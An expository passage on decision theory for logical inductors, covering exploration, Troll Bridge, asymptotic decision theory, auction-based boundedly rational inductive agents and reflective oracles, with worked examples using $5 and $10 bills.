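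The same reply concedes that the solution doesn't extend to the cases that motivated the problem, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an act would bring and must generalise from experience. Suppose a sealed envelope replaces the $10 bill, and the amount inside depends on a computation that the agent has no time to run. If the agent had opened many envelopes and usually found $10, traders could learn to expect $10 from the next one. But if it always takes the $5, they have no such record. Even if someone later proves how much was in an envelope, the bets on what the agent would have received are void because it declined the envelope.

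### Exploration

A natural remedy is to make the agent try each act now and then. Garrabrant's version adds two rules to the agent's program, both using a small threshold ε, such as 1%. The agent takes the $10 if the price of "the agent takes the $10" is below ε, and takes the $5 if the price of "the agent takes the $5" is below ε. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before.

Under the first rule, a very low forecast that the agent will take the $10 causes the agent to take it. While the market undervalues the $10 bill, the sentence "the agent takes the $10" is true exactly when its price is below 1 cent. This makes it a paradoxical sentence with a threshold of 1%, so its price tends to 1 cent and the agent takes the $10 on roughly one day in a hundred. No efficient trader can reliably tell which days these will be, so the rich trader can't withdraw its bets in time.

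On the first such day, the rich trader loses about $998 to the others, whose wealth nearly doubles. If everyone keeps betting in proportion to their wealth, the market's estimate for the $10 bill is about $4.79 after ten of these days and $6.09 after eleven. The agent then prefers the $10. If it explores once every hundred days, it reaches this point after about 1,100 days. From then on it takes the $5 only to explore and earns about $9.95 a day on average.

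Losing 5 cents a day does little harm, but other acts are more dangerous to try. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that explores forever in a world with irreversible traps will eventually fall into one. Agents that don't use logical induction face the same problem. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about a paper written with Marcus Hutter, reports that in any environment that is even minimally difficult and dangerous, an agent that explores enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit explores enough to kill itself. The post recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party.

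A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argued that an agent in this theory learns mostly from simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same choice, and see what happened when the smaller agent explored. Each agent then has only a small chance of exploring disastrously itself. But some agents in the sequence still have to explore, and the post's author answered that learning from others doesn't make any of them explore less often.

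The post favors an agent that explores only when it expects to gain more utility from the information than it loses by exploring. The usual setting for logical inductors can't represent that reasoning because it gives each day a separate utility, so nothing the agent does today can reduce tomorrow's utility.

### An explored act is not a chosen act

Even when an agent loses little by exploring, it may get the wrong answer, because exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an act unpredictably. The result can be different if others could predict the act.

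Recall the predictor that shares the agent's beliefs and pays a bonus of 100p dollars, where p is the price of "the agent takes the $5". We saw that an agent with the payoff formulas takes the $10. Suppose now that the agent has to learn the payoffs and explores on 1% of days:

| Usual act | Price of "takes the $5" | Bonus | Total with the $5 | Total with the $10 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
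| the $5 | 99 cents | $99 | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| the $10 | 1 cent | $1 | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 earns $109 on the rare days when it takes the $10, because the predictor doesn't foresee these days and still pays its $99 bonus. The traders correctly learn that taking the $10 goes with earning $5 more, and the agent switches. As the market learns about the switch, the bonus falls to $1. If the agent now explores by taking the $5, it receives only $6, because the predictor didn't expect that either. So the agent continues to take the $10, although it earned about $93 a day more when it usually took the $5.

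A causal decision theorist wouldn't call this a mistake, since the price is already fixed when the agent chooses. Garrabrant counts it as a failure because an agent that reliably took the $5 would be far richer, and the agent never learns from exploration what reliably taking the $5 is worth.

The problem disappears if the predictor also foresees the exploration days and pays $100 exactly when the agent will take the $5. Taking the $5 then brings $105, while taking the $10 brings $10, so the agent learns to take the $5 after a few explorations.

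Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the value of each act from the rewards it has received. Such a program can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Always taking the $5 isn't ratifiable in the game with the weaker predictor, because an agent with that policy would still get $5 more by taking the $10.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the agent cooperates with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. When the agent defects to explore, the opponent doesn't predict this and cooperates anyway, so the agent does better and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent sees no connection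 between its own act on a given day and the opponent's.

The exploration rule can make the agent miss out on money in a game against a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor puts $100 in a glass box only if the agent, on seeing the money, would leave the $10 bill beside the box. If the agent saw a full box infinitely often, it would have left the bill each time, and the market would become nearly certain that it leaves the bill whenever the box is full. But once the market is more than 99% certain, the exploration rule makes the agent take the bill. So the box can be full only finitely many times. After that, the predictor always leaves the box empty because it predicts that the agent would take the bill.

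In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying on its side of a river, 1 for crossing the bridge safely, and 0 if a troll blows up the bridge as the agent crosses. The troll does this exactly when the agent is exploring. If the agent starts with a low estimate for crossing, it crosses only to explore, and the bridge blows up every time. The market then correctly forecasts a utility of 0 given that the agent crosses, and the agent never learns that it could have crossed safely when not exploring. *Musings on Exploration* considers this an unfair test, because a troll could target almost any method of experimenting, and agents learn about causes by experimenting.

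*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent's estimate of what would happen if it took an act should equal its conditional expectation given that act, since otherwise a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent. But the post calls Troll Bridge a real concern, because an agent that reasons this way behaves foolishly there. One possible solution it suggests is to keep the two estimates equal in value but still treat them as different things.

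### Exploring less and less

An agent that always explores on 1% of days can never get closer to optimal behaviour than that 1% allows. The post *density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, looks for an exploration rate that falls to zero but still bankrupts any trader who keeps making a good act look bad.

If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the expected total number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A rich enough trader can survive the losses it takes when the agent explores, and so mislead the agent forever. A rate of 1/n works better, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the trader can place its misleading bets only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which may be the days that matter most to the agent. The exploration rates on those days are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to 1, so a rich enough trader can still survive its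 losses.

The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often on every selection of days that an efficient trader could pick out. The post gives each such selection X a positive weight p(X), and the weights sum to 1. On the kth day of X, the selection adds p(X)/k to the agent's probability of exploring. If the powers of two have a weight of one tenth, the agent has at least a 1% chance of exploring on day 1,024, the tenth power of two. Over all the powers of two, the expected number of explorations is at least one tenth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Each selection's contribution still falls to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring.

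This calculation assumes real randomness. An agent without it has to explore pseudorandomly, as in Garrabrant's rules, and then we have to prove that it does explore. The obvious proof uses a trader that sells "the agent explores today" on each selected day, at a price near 1/k on the kth such day. If exploration eventually stopped, the trader would collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars and pay out only finitely often, so it would exploit the market.

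*a difficulty with density zero exploration* points out that this fails if news of exploration arrives late. A trader that sells a share every day may owe $1 on each share whose result is still unknown, so its possible debt has no limit. If it instead waits for each result before selling again, and the result for day k arrives only by day 2^k, then it sells on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on. It collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … dollars, which is less than $2. The opportunity shrinks while the trader waits, whereas in the earlier proofs it kept returning at full size, so waiting did no harm.

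The author later marked the post as deprecated. If the delay has a known limit that a program can calculate quickly enough, the agent's exploration can cover the days on which the patient trader sells. The price on the kth of these days is near 1/k, so the trader's takings again add up to infinity. Under this assumption, exploration happens infinitely often. But it can still lead the agent into a trap, and the explored acts are still unexpected.

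### Changing what the traders forecast

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tries to get the missing estimates directly from the traders. Each trader receives a possible act as an extra input and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. The market produces a separate set of prices for each act, and the agent picks the act with the best expected outcome according to its prices.

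The scheme then settles the bets that the traders made when given the actual act as input. So a trader can forecast correctly for the $5 and absurdly for the $10 without losing anything, as long as the agent takes the $5. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably still produces false estimates for untaken acts, and offers it as a natural baseline.

Asymptotic decision theory avoids conditional bets. It describes a decision problem by a function called an embedder, which takes any policy as input and returns the payoff that policy would get. For the predictor with the bonus, a suitable embedder returns $105 for "always take the $5" and $10 for "always take the $10". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff and follows it, so it takes the $5.

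The market can learn the payoffs that an embedder returns even if the agent never explores. The payoff for "always take the $5", for example, is the result of a computation, so the deductive process can reveal it whatever the agent did. A trader that misprices it therefore loses money.

The agent also has to find out which embedder describes its situation. It starts from a finite list of candidates and discards any that, when given the agent itself as input, doesn't predict the payoff the agent actually expects. It then chooses the remaining embedder that predicts the highest payoff. According to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, the theory's main success is handling problems like the one with the bonus, but it hasn't generalised well to others.

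The standard counterexample is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and worst if they crash. Suppose both drivers use asymptotic decision theory, and one candidate embedder, the "spoofer", models an opponent who knows which policy the agent has put in. Such an opponent would learn to swerve against "always go straight", so going straight has an excellent result under the spoofer. The spoofer also passes the test, because putting in the agent itself recovers the real game. Both drivers therefore choose the spoofer, go straight and crash.

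Whether this really happens is disputed. One objection is that the spoofer would keep predicting a win after repeated crashes, so it would fail the test and the agent would discard it. The counterargument is that the test uses the spoofer's prediction for the agent itself, which is a crash, and that prediction is correct. It seems to matter whether embedders must treat two policies alike when they end up choosing the same acts. The original theory has this requirement, which would exclude the spoofer.

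The theory also has problems that are less disputed. One is an error in the proof that the agent does as well as every policy on its list. Suppose two copies of the agent each receive $1 if they make the same move. "Always left" earns each copy $1 if both follow it, and so does "always right", so the agent values the two policies equally and chooses each with probability one half. But copies that choose independently match only half the time, so each earns 50 cents on average.

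Choosing the most promising embedder would also fail if the list of candidates were infinite. For example, a button might give the agent an electric shock every time the agent presses it. For every number n, some embedder predicts n shocks followed by endless rewards. The agent would keep pressing the button forever, because after each shock some embedder still predicts that the rewards will start with the next press.

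*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* proposes a stricter test: an embedder must predict reality correctly for the policy the agent finally selects. This would exclude the spoofer, but the post suggests that it might also turn the theory back into something like the agent that compares conditional estimates, and so lose the bonus again.

### Choosing a policy early

*Predictable Exploration* starts from the problem that the bonus exposed and considers whether an agent could explore in a way that others can predict, which would show it the value of reliably taking the $5. But if the agent's own market can also predict the exploration, the market's estimates for the other acts become unreliable again. The post therefore has the agent choose using prices from a much earlier day. The early market can't predict when the agent will explore, but others who have computed for longer can. To avoid wasting its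 later knowledge, the agent uses the early market only to choose a policy, meaning a rule for responding to later prices. In a prisoner's dilemma, one such policy is to cooperate slightly more often than it expects the other player to.

Choosing policies early also bears on Garrabrant's second obstacle, in which an agent that has learned a fact can no longer act on the policy it would have chosen beforehand. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. On heads, a powerful predictor who hasn't seen the coin pays a $100 bonus if it expects that the agent would have taken the $5 on tails. Before the toss, the best policy is to take the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads, which earns an average of $57.50. But once the agent has seen tails, no bonus is on offer, so it takes the $10. The predictor expects this and pays nothing on heads,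 so the agent averages $10. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets, since someone who declines to answer even when she has nothing to hide can more easily keep a secret when she has one. Updateless decision theory solves such problems for ordinary probabilities by choosing a policy from the agent's original beliefs. A logical inductor has no original beliefs about computations, only the prices of earlier days, when it had reasoned less. As *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains, its construction ignores only what the agent has learned about which logical theory is true, and the agent still acts on what it has learned about computations. An early market can choose the better policy if it has learned how the game works before it learns how the coin landed, but *Predictable Exploration* gives no rule for how early a market can be and still choose sensibly.

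## Replacing conditional forecasts with bids for the right to choose

A bet on what the $10 bill would have brought is void whenever the agent takes the $5, so a trader can be wrong about the $10 forever without losing money. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces such bets with a scheme in which a program that favours an option can gain or lose money only by getting the agent to take it.

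The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. On day t it sees a finite set of options, picks one, and states an estimate of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and learns nothing about the other options. The theory doesn't define what rewards those options would have given. The agent is myopic, meaning it tries to get the highest reward today and ignores effects on later days.

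The agent learns from a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option every day and gives a promise, which is a forecast of the reward for taking that option. The list might contain every program that runs within some time limit.

### Two requirements

Let eₜ be the agent's estimate on day t and rₜ its reward. The first requirement, no overestimation, concerns the average

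[(e₁ − r₁) + … + (eₙ − rₙ)] / n.

For every positive margin, this average must eventually stay below that margin. The requirement is weak by itself because it allows estimates that are too low. For example, an agent that always takes the $5 bill and always estimates zero satisfies it.

The other requirement, coverage, prevents the agent from ignoring good advice. Let hₜ be the promise of a hypothesis h on day t. The agent rejects h on that day if hₜ is greater than eₜ. If it rejects h on only finitely many days, coverage requires nothing more. If it rejects h infinitely often, there must be a set of test days on which the agent took the option that h recommended. The record of h is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test days so far, and it must tend to minus infinity along the days on which the agent rejects h. So the agent may keep rejecting h only if it keeps testing h's advice and the rewards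 fall short of h's promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements a boundedly rational inductive agent. If $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises 1 has a record of exactly zero on any test days. The agent therefore can't reject it forever, and its estimate must eventually stay at 1. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent must take the $10 on nearly all days.

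### The auction

An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each day has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis bids its promise or all the money it has, whichever is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

The winner's wealth therefore changes by rₜ − eₜ plus its allowance, and every other hypothesis gains only its allowance. All hypotheses start with zero wealth. In the paper's example, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(t × i²) on day t. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound over time, but the total handed out on day t is about 1.64/t, which shrinks to zero.

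The estimates exceed the rewards by the amount that the winners lose. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the winners' total loss can't exceed the total allowance. Since the average allowance per day tends to zero, this proves no overestimation. To show coverage, suppose a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid. It must have less money than it promises, and therefore less than 1. Its allowances add up to infinity, so it must have lost nearly all of them, which can happen only if it won auctions and delivered less than it promised.

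The auction takes far less computation than a logical inductor, whose market maker has to search for prices that account for all the traders at once. The auction only has to find the largest of a finite number of bids, because hypotheses further down the list can start receiving their allowance later. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent needs that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow almost as slowly as one likes.

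The agent needs at least a little more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, but would keep rejecting it whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1.

### Five dollars or ten

The rich trader of the previous section could bet against the $10 bill directly, but in the auction a hypothesis can oppose it only by bidding more for the $5 bill.

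Suppose there are three hypotheses. The "honest five" recommends the $5 bill, promises $5 and has $1,000. The "inflated five" also recommends the $5 bill but promises $10, and has $20. The "modest ten" recommends the $10 bill, promises $9 and has $6. Leaving out the allowances, the auction goes as follows:

| Day | Honest five bids | Inflated five bids | Modest ten bids | Agent takes | Winner's wealth afterwards |
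|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $10 | $6 | the $5 | $15 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 | $6 | the $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $5 | $10 | $6 | the $5 | $5 |
| 4 | $5 | $5 | $6 | the $10 | $10 |
| 5 | $5 | $5 | $9 | the $10 | $11 |

The modest ten gains $1 a day from day 5 onwards, unless another hypothesis bids more than $9 to choose the same bill. This competition pushes the winning bid towards $10.

If the inflated five had started with $1,000,000, like the rich trader, it could have kept the agent taking the $5 bill for about 200,000 days. But it would have paid $5 on each of those days, while the rich trader's bets were free.

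### Why hypotheses have to make promises

A simpler rule would be to follow whichever hypothesis has brought the highest rewards so far. Oesterheld and colleagues show how this fails. Suppose the agent chooses a number from a list each day and receives that number as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number. A worse policy takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tries the better policy only when the numbers are 0.3 and 0.4, and the worse one only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, it gets 0.4 each time from the better policy and 0.6 from the worse one. It then concludes that the worse policy is better.

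Promises correct this bias. The better policy can promise 0.4 on the poor days and 0.9 on the rich ones. Both promises hold wherever the agent tests it, so the agent can't go on estimating 0.6 when 0.9 is available. Testing at random would also remove the bias, but only if the environment can't predict the random choices, and the researchers didn't want their theory to depend on that condition.

### Lotteries and digits of pi

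If some option provably pays at least Lₜ on day t, and a hypothesis can find that option and compute Lₜ in the available time, then the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of Lₜ, up to an error that shrinks to zero. If an option is a lottery whose payoffs are independent random draws with means that a hypothesis can compute, then with probability 1 the agent does at least as well in the long run as it would by always taking that option.

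The argument also covers pseudorandom payoffs. Suppose that each day the agent can take either a sum xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1, and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the sum and promises xₜ is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. If the digits look random to the agent, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 exceeds its promise by an average of 0.01 per test. The agent can't reject that hypothesis forever either, and the same is true for any other promise below one half. Its estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of xₜ and one half, and in the long run its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent's average reward approaches 0.65, which it can get only by betting on nearly all the days with 0.3 and taking the sum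 on nearly all the days with 0.8.

The digits have to look random to any program with as much computing time as the agent, not just to the hypotheses. The agent's own computation picks the test days, so if that computation could predict the digits, the agent might happen to test the bet only on days when the digit was 0.

### When the environment predicts the choice

The theory also covers a problem in which an omniscient agent, knowing its own choice, would always prefer the other option. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the certain 0.5, and pays nothing otherwise. The risky option therefore pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so any hypothesis that wins the auction by recommending it loses its whole bid. The share of days on which the agent takes the certain 0.5 tends to 100%, and the agent never has to work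 out what the risky option would have paid.

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have got by following the best fixed advice, if the rewards on offer had stayed the same. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard for environments that predict the agent. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability p. A yields a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and B yields p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have yielded 1. An agent that always takes B gets only 0.25 but has no regret, so minimising regret leads to the lower reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent whose actual choice determines p learns to take A, because taking A yields the 0.75 that a hypothesis promises for it.

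That depends on the predictor foreseeing each individual choice. The previous section's weaker predictor based its bonus on the agent's usual behaviour, so an unexpected $10 choice would still earn about $109. A hypothesis recommending the $10 could then outbid one that promised $104 for the $5, and the agent would lose the bonus as before.

### Two such agents in a game

A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes is possible in some class of games, and there is one for these agents. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee by sticking to one act, whatever the other player does. If a distribution over pairs of acts gives each player more than its maximin payoff on average, then for any two lists of hypotheses there are two agents that meet both requirements and whose long-run frequencies of play are as close to that distribution as one likes. Conversely, if the lists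 include some very simple hypotheses, such as "always defect and expect 0.3", each player eventually averages at least its maximin payoff.

In a prisoner's dilemma, let both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting guarantees a player only 0.3, and steady cooperation gives both more, so it is among the permitted outcomes. The proof constructs two agents that always estimate 0.5. They cooperate and test nothing on, say, 98% of days. On the other days, one player tests an act while the other defects. Any hypothesis that promised more than 0.5 then gets 0.3 if it recommended defecting and 0 if it recommended cooperating, so its record falls by at least 0.2 per test. Both players average about 0.69, well above their estimates, so neither overestimates.

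Both agents care only about today's reward, so they don't cooperate out of fear of later retaliation, as agents do in the usual folk theorems for repeated games. But they must coordinate their test days using shared randomness that the hypotheses can't predict. The theorem therefore shows what the two requirements allow, but not what two separately built auctions would do.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld explains that exact copies should learn to cooperate, since a winning bid to defect wins in both auctions and brings only the payoff for mutual defection. Hypotheses can prevent this cooperation if they rely on something that differs between the two agents, such as private random numbers. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were fairly simple. He adds that other versions of the paper use different assumptions to derive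 Nash equilibria, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

### The price of testing

A logical inductor can test a new trader with little harm, because a trader with little money barely moves the prices. But an agent can't take a small fraction of an option, so to test a hypothesis it has to do what the hypothesis recommends. As Oesterheld tells Filan, this includes hypotheses that are a complete disaster. The allowances never run out, so the agent may keep following bad recommendations forever, though less and less often.

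With the paper's example of an allowance, the agent can learn to take the $10 after very few mistakes. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $10 bill and promises exactly $10. After one day it has $10, and from then on every winning bid is at least $10. Whenever the agent takes the $5 after that, the winning hypothesis loses at least $5. All the other hypotheses together receive about $93 in the first million days, so the agent takes the $5 on at most about 20 of those days. The agent that explored on 1% of days would have taken it about 10,000 times.

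But if the only hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill is tenth on the list, it receives a hundredth as much as it would in first place. It must then save up more than $5 to outbid an honest $5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ days. A more generous allowance of 1/(√t × i²) reduces the wait to about 660 days. But when the good hypothesis is first on the list, this allowance also lets the others make the agent take the $5 bill on up to about 2,600 of the first million days. Oesterheld describes the same trade-off to Filan, saying that an agent that finds good hypotheses quickly also spends more time on nonsense.

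The accounting understates the harm of a dangerous act. Rewards can't fall below zero and the agent ignores later days, so in the theory an act that destroys the agent counts as one bad day.

### What the agent no longer forecasts

A logical inductor prices every sentence, but a boundedly rational inductive agent states only one number a day, its estimate for the option it takes. One could try to recover probabilities by having the agent choose the highest price it would pay for a share that pays $1 if a sentence is true, but it has to keep testing hypotheses that recommend other prices. Oesterheld says that even for fair coin tosses, the agent would give every possible answer infinitely often, though the fraction of days on which it gives the right answer would tend to 100%. The paper leaves open whether stronger requirements could restore the coherence of a logical inductor's prices.

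The agent also doesn't forecast its own action. A hypothesis may privately predict what the agent will do before bidding, but the auction never puts a price on "the agent takes the $10". This removes the self-defeating forecasts described in the earlier sections. It also means the auction alone doesn't give the agent an estimate of how likely it is to follow a plan.

Plans with several steps are difficult to handle in the auction in any case. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that hypotheses could bid for the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A hypothesis with a good plan would then have to account for the risk that a foolish bidder takes over partway through. If a ten-step plan earns $100 at the end, and each of the nine steps after the first carries a 1% chance that such a bidder takes over and ruins the plan, it is worth only about $91.

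### Related work since 2023

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions for tasks with several steps. The bidders are language-model agents that share one model but have different instructions. The winner of each step pays its bid to the winner of the step before, so an agent can profit by setting up a good position for the next one. The paper traces the idea to Baum's Hayek machine, an earlier system in which simple rules competed in this way. On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but reached only 43.9% on average. The same model without those limits scored 51.9%. A new agent bids just above its strongest rival, so it is tested at least once, but the system deletes agents that go bankrupt. A good agent can therefore disappear through bad luck. The endless allowance in the 2023 theory prevents this.

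*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies how to test advice without following it. In its model, a government chooses policies and an opposition recommends others, but the public sees only the results of the government's choices. One side knows everything the other knows and more, and both care only about being judged the better informed. If they commit to their choices at the same time, the public can identify the better-informed side in the long run by scoring each period and averaging the scores. If one side sees the other's choice first, no such scoring rule works in general. Even when identification is possible, the government may choose badly in order to score well. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can secure more than half of the best achievable welfare, which is no better than choosing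 at random.

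## Randomising oracles and agents that predict each other

The auction avoids self-defeating forecasts by never forecasting the agent's action. A reflective oracle does forecast the action, and gets it exactly right because it can give some of its answers at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it to describe players who can reason about one another even though each is an ordinary program in the others' world.

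In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A player with the halting oracle mentioned earlier could predict any ordinary program, but it couldn't in general predict an opponent that consults the same oracle. The players also can't run each other's code, because each simulation would have to simulate the other player in turn, and neither would finish.

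### Questions about programs that use the oracle

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p. The program may toss coins and may query the oracle itself. Roughly, the query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is sure to stop with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0;
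- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random.

Each answer is independent of all the others, even when a program repeats a query.

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.8, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If M's probability of outputting 1 were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer 1, and M would always output 0. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always output 1. So M must output 1 with probability exactly 0.8, which means the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.2. Fallenstein and colleagues give the same example with a threshold of one half.

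### Why a consistent oracle exists

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to M's query, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The rules require x to be 1 if 1 − x is above 0.8, and 0 if 1 − x is below 0.8. If 1 − x is exactly 0.8, they allow any x from 0 to 1.

If we plot the allowed values of x against M's probability of outputting 1, we get a step with a vertical segment at 0.8. The line for M's behaviour crosses this segment at x = 0.2. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer at equality, only the two ends of the segment would remain, and the graphs would never meet. Logical induction handles the same kind of jump by requiring traders to replace it with a steep slope.

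Kakutani's theorem, which Christiano and colleagues used for their 2013 reflection principle, covers rules like this one. It requires that the rule always allow at least one value, that it allow everything between any two allowed values, and that its graph contain its boundary. An oracle that could not randomise would fail the second condition, because at equality it could answer 0 or 1 but nothing in between.

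The full proof covers all programs and queries at once. It assigns a probability to every answer and every output, and requires that these fit together at each step of a computation. For example, if a program's next step is a query that the oracle answers with 1 with probability q, the program's probability of outputting 1 must be

(1 − q) × (the probability after an answer of 0) + q × (the probability after an answer of 1).

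There are infinitely many of these probabilities, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 30% and 50%. Different reflective oracles may use different numbers.

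### Matching pennies

Suppose an agent chooses between acts 0 and 1, and has a program that computes their utilities, u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a second program, E, that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. This is true exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent takes act 1 if the oracle answers yes and act 0 if it answers no. If act 0 is taking the $5 bill, worth 0.5, and act 1 is taking the $10 bill, worth 1, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.75 and the agent takes the $10. The agent can evaluate acts it never takes, because the first program computes the utility of both acts.

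The program that computes the utilities can contain other agents that use the same oracle. Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where the first wins a dollar if the sides match and the second wins it if they don't. Let p be the probability that the first plays heads, and q the probability that the second does. If act 1 is heads, the first player's program E outputs 1 with probability q, and the second player's outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

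If the first player were certain to play heads, the second would be certain to play tails, and the first would then play tails instead. Every other combination leads to a similar contradiction, except when p and q are both one half. Both queries are then exactly at the threshold, each player is indifferent, and the oracle's random answers determine which side each player plays.

Each player's frequency depends on what makes the other player indifferent. Suppose the guard in the example with the $4 and $1 boxes no longer follows the forecast, but wins a dollar whenever he catches the agent. The agent is indifferent only if the guard watches the left box 80% of the time, and the guard is indifferent only if the agent goes left half the time. So the agent goes left on about 50% of days, compared with 80% against the guard who followed the forecast.

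Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. If a game has several equilibria, the one they play depends on the oracle, much as whether the three friends met could depend on the market maker's search order.

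### Exact and approximate indifference

The contrary program with its threshold of 0.8 resembles the agent that goes left whenever the price of "left" is below 80 cents. But the oracle makes the program's probability of returning 1 exactly 0.8, while the market's price only tends to 80 cents, and the small remaining gap determines the agent's choice each day. If we run the contrary program many times, the share of 1s converges to 80% with probability 1, because the oracle's answers are independent, whereas the agent's share of left choices only has to keep returning close to 80%. A predictor with enough computing power can calculate the gap in the price and so predict the agent's choice, but even another user of the oracle can't predict its random answers.

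No program can be a reflective oracle. If one were, another program could use its code, instead of asking it, to estimate how likely each answer was, and then always do the opposite of the likelier one. The oracle would have to predict that program's output with certainty, and it would be wrong. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Jan Leike and others showed in 2016 that a program can approach some reflective oracles through successive guesses, though it can't calculate how accurate its current guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result to game strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know which game they are in. A logical inductor, by contrast, has a definite price every day that a computer can calculate and an agent can use.

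A finite set of queries is easier. Suppose there are n queries about programs that query only one another, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers to all n queries. For the contrary program's single query, the game has three players.

### A market built from a bounded oracle

A bounded reflective oracle guarantees correct answers only for programs that stop within a time limit and query only other such programs. With this oracle, we can rebuild logical induction so that the market is a single program that produces worlds at random. The price of a sentence is the probability that it is true in the world the program produces.

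Each time the program runs, it picks a trader and a budget at random, with smaller budgets more likely. The trader outputs a condition, such as "A or B is true", and the program samples a world from its own distribution, given that condition. It gets the probabilities of its own outputs from the oracle. If the trader may have overspent its budget, the program ignores the condition and samples from the market's distribution. Occasionally the program produces a completely random world, so that no world becomes too unlikely for the oracle to measure accurately.

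Leaving out the random worlds, suppose the program picks traders who name A half the time and traders who name "not A" 30% of the time, and uses no condition in the other 20% of cases. The price p of A must then satisfy

p = 0.5 + 0.2p,

so A costs 62.5 cents.

Each trader contributes a probability distribution over worlds instead of a formula for its orders, and the market is the average of these distributions. The oracle replaces the market maker's search. Each day a trader spreads $1 over the possible worlds and receives T/P dollars, where T is the probability it gave the true world and P is the market's probability for that world. If the market gives A a probability of 62.5%, a trader that puts its whole dollar on A receives $1.60 if A is true and nothing otherwise, as if it had bought shares of A at 62.5 cents each. Betting on "not A" has the same effect as selling A.

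Only the combined distribution serves as a forecast, because a trader's own distribution needn't match its beliefs. If a trader considers A 70% likely and the price is 62.5 cents, it expects to gain most by putting all its probability on A.

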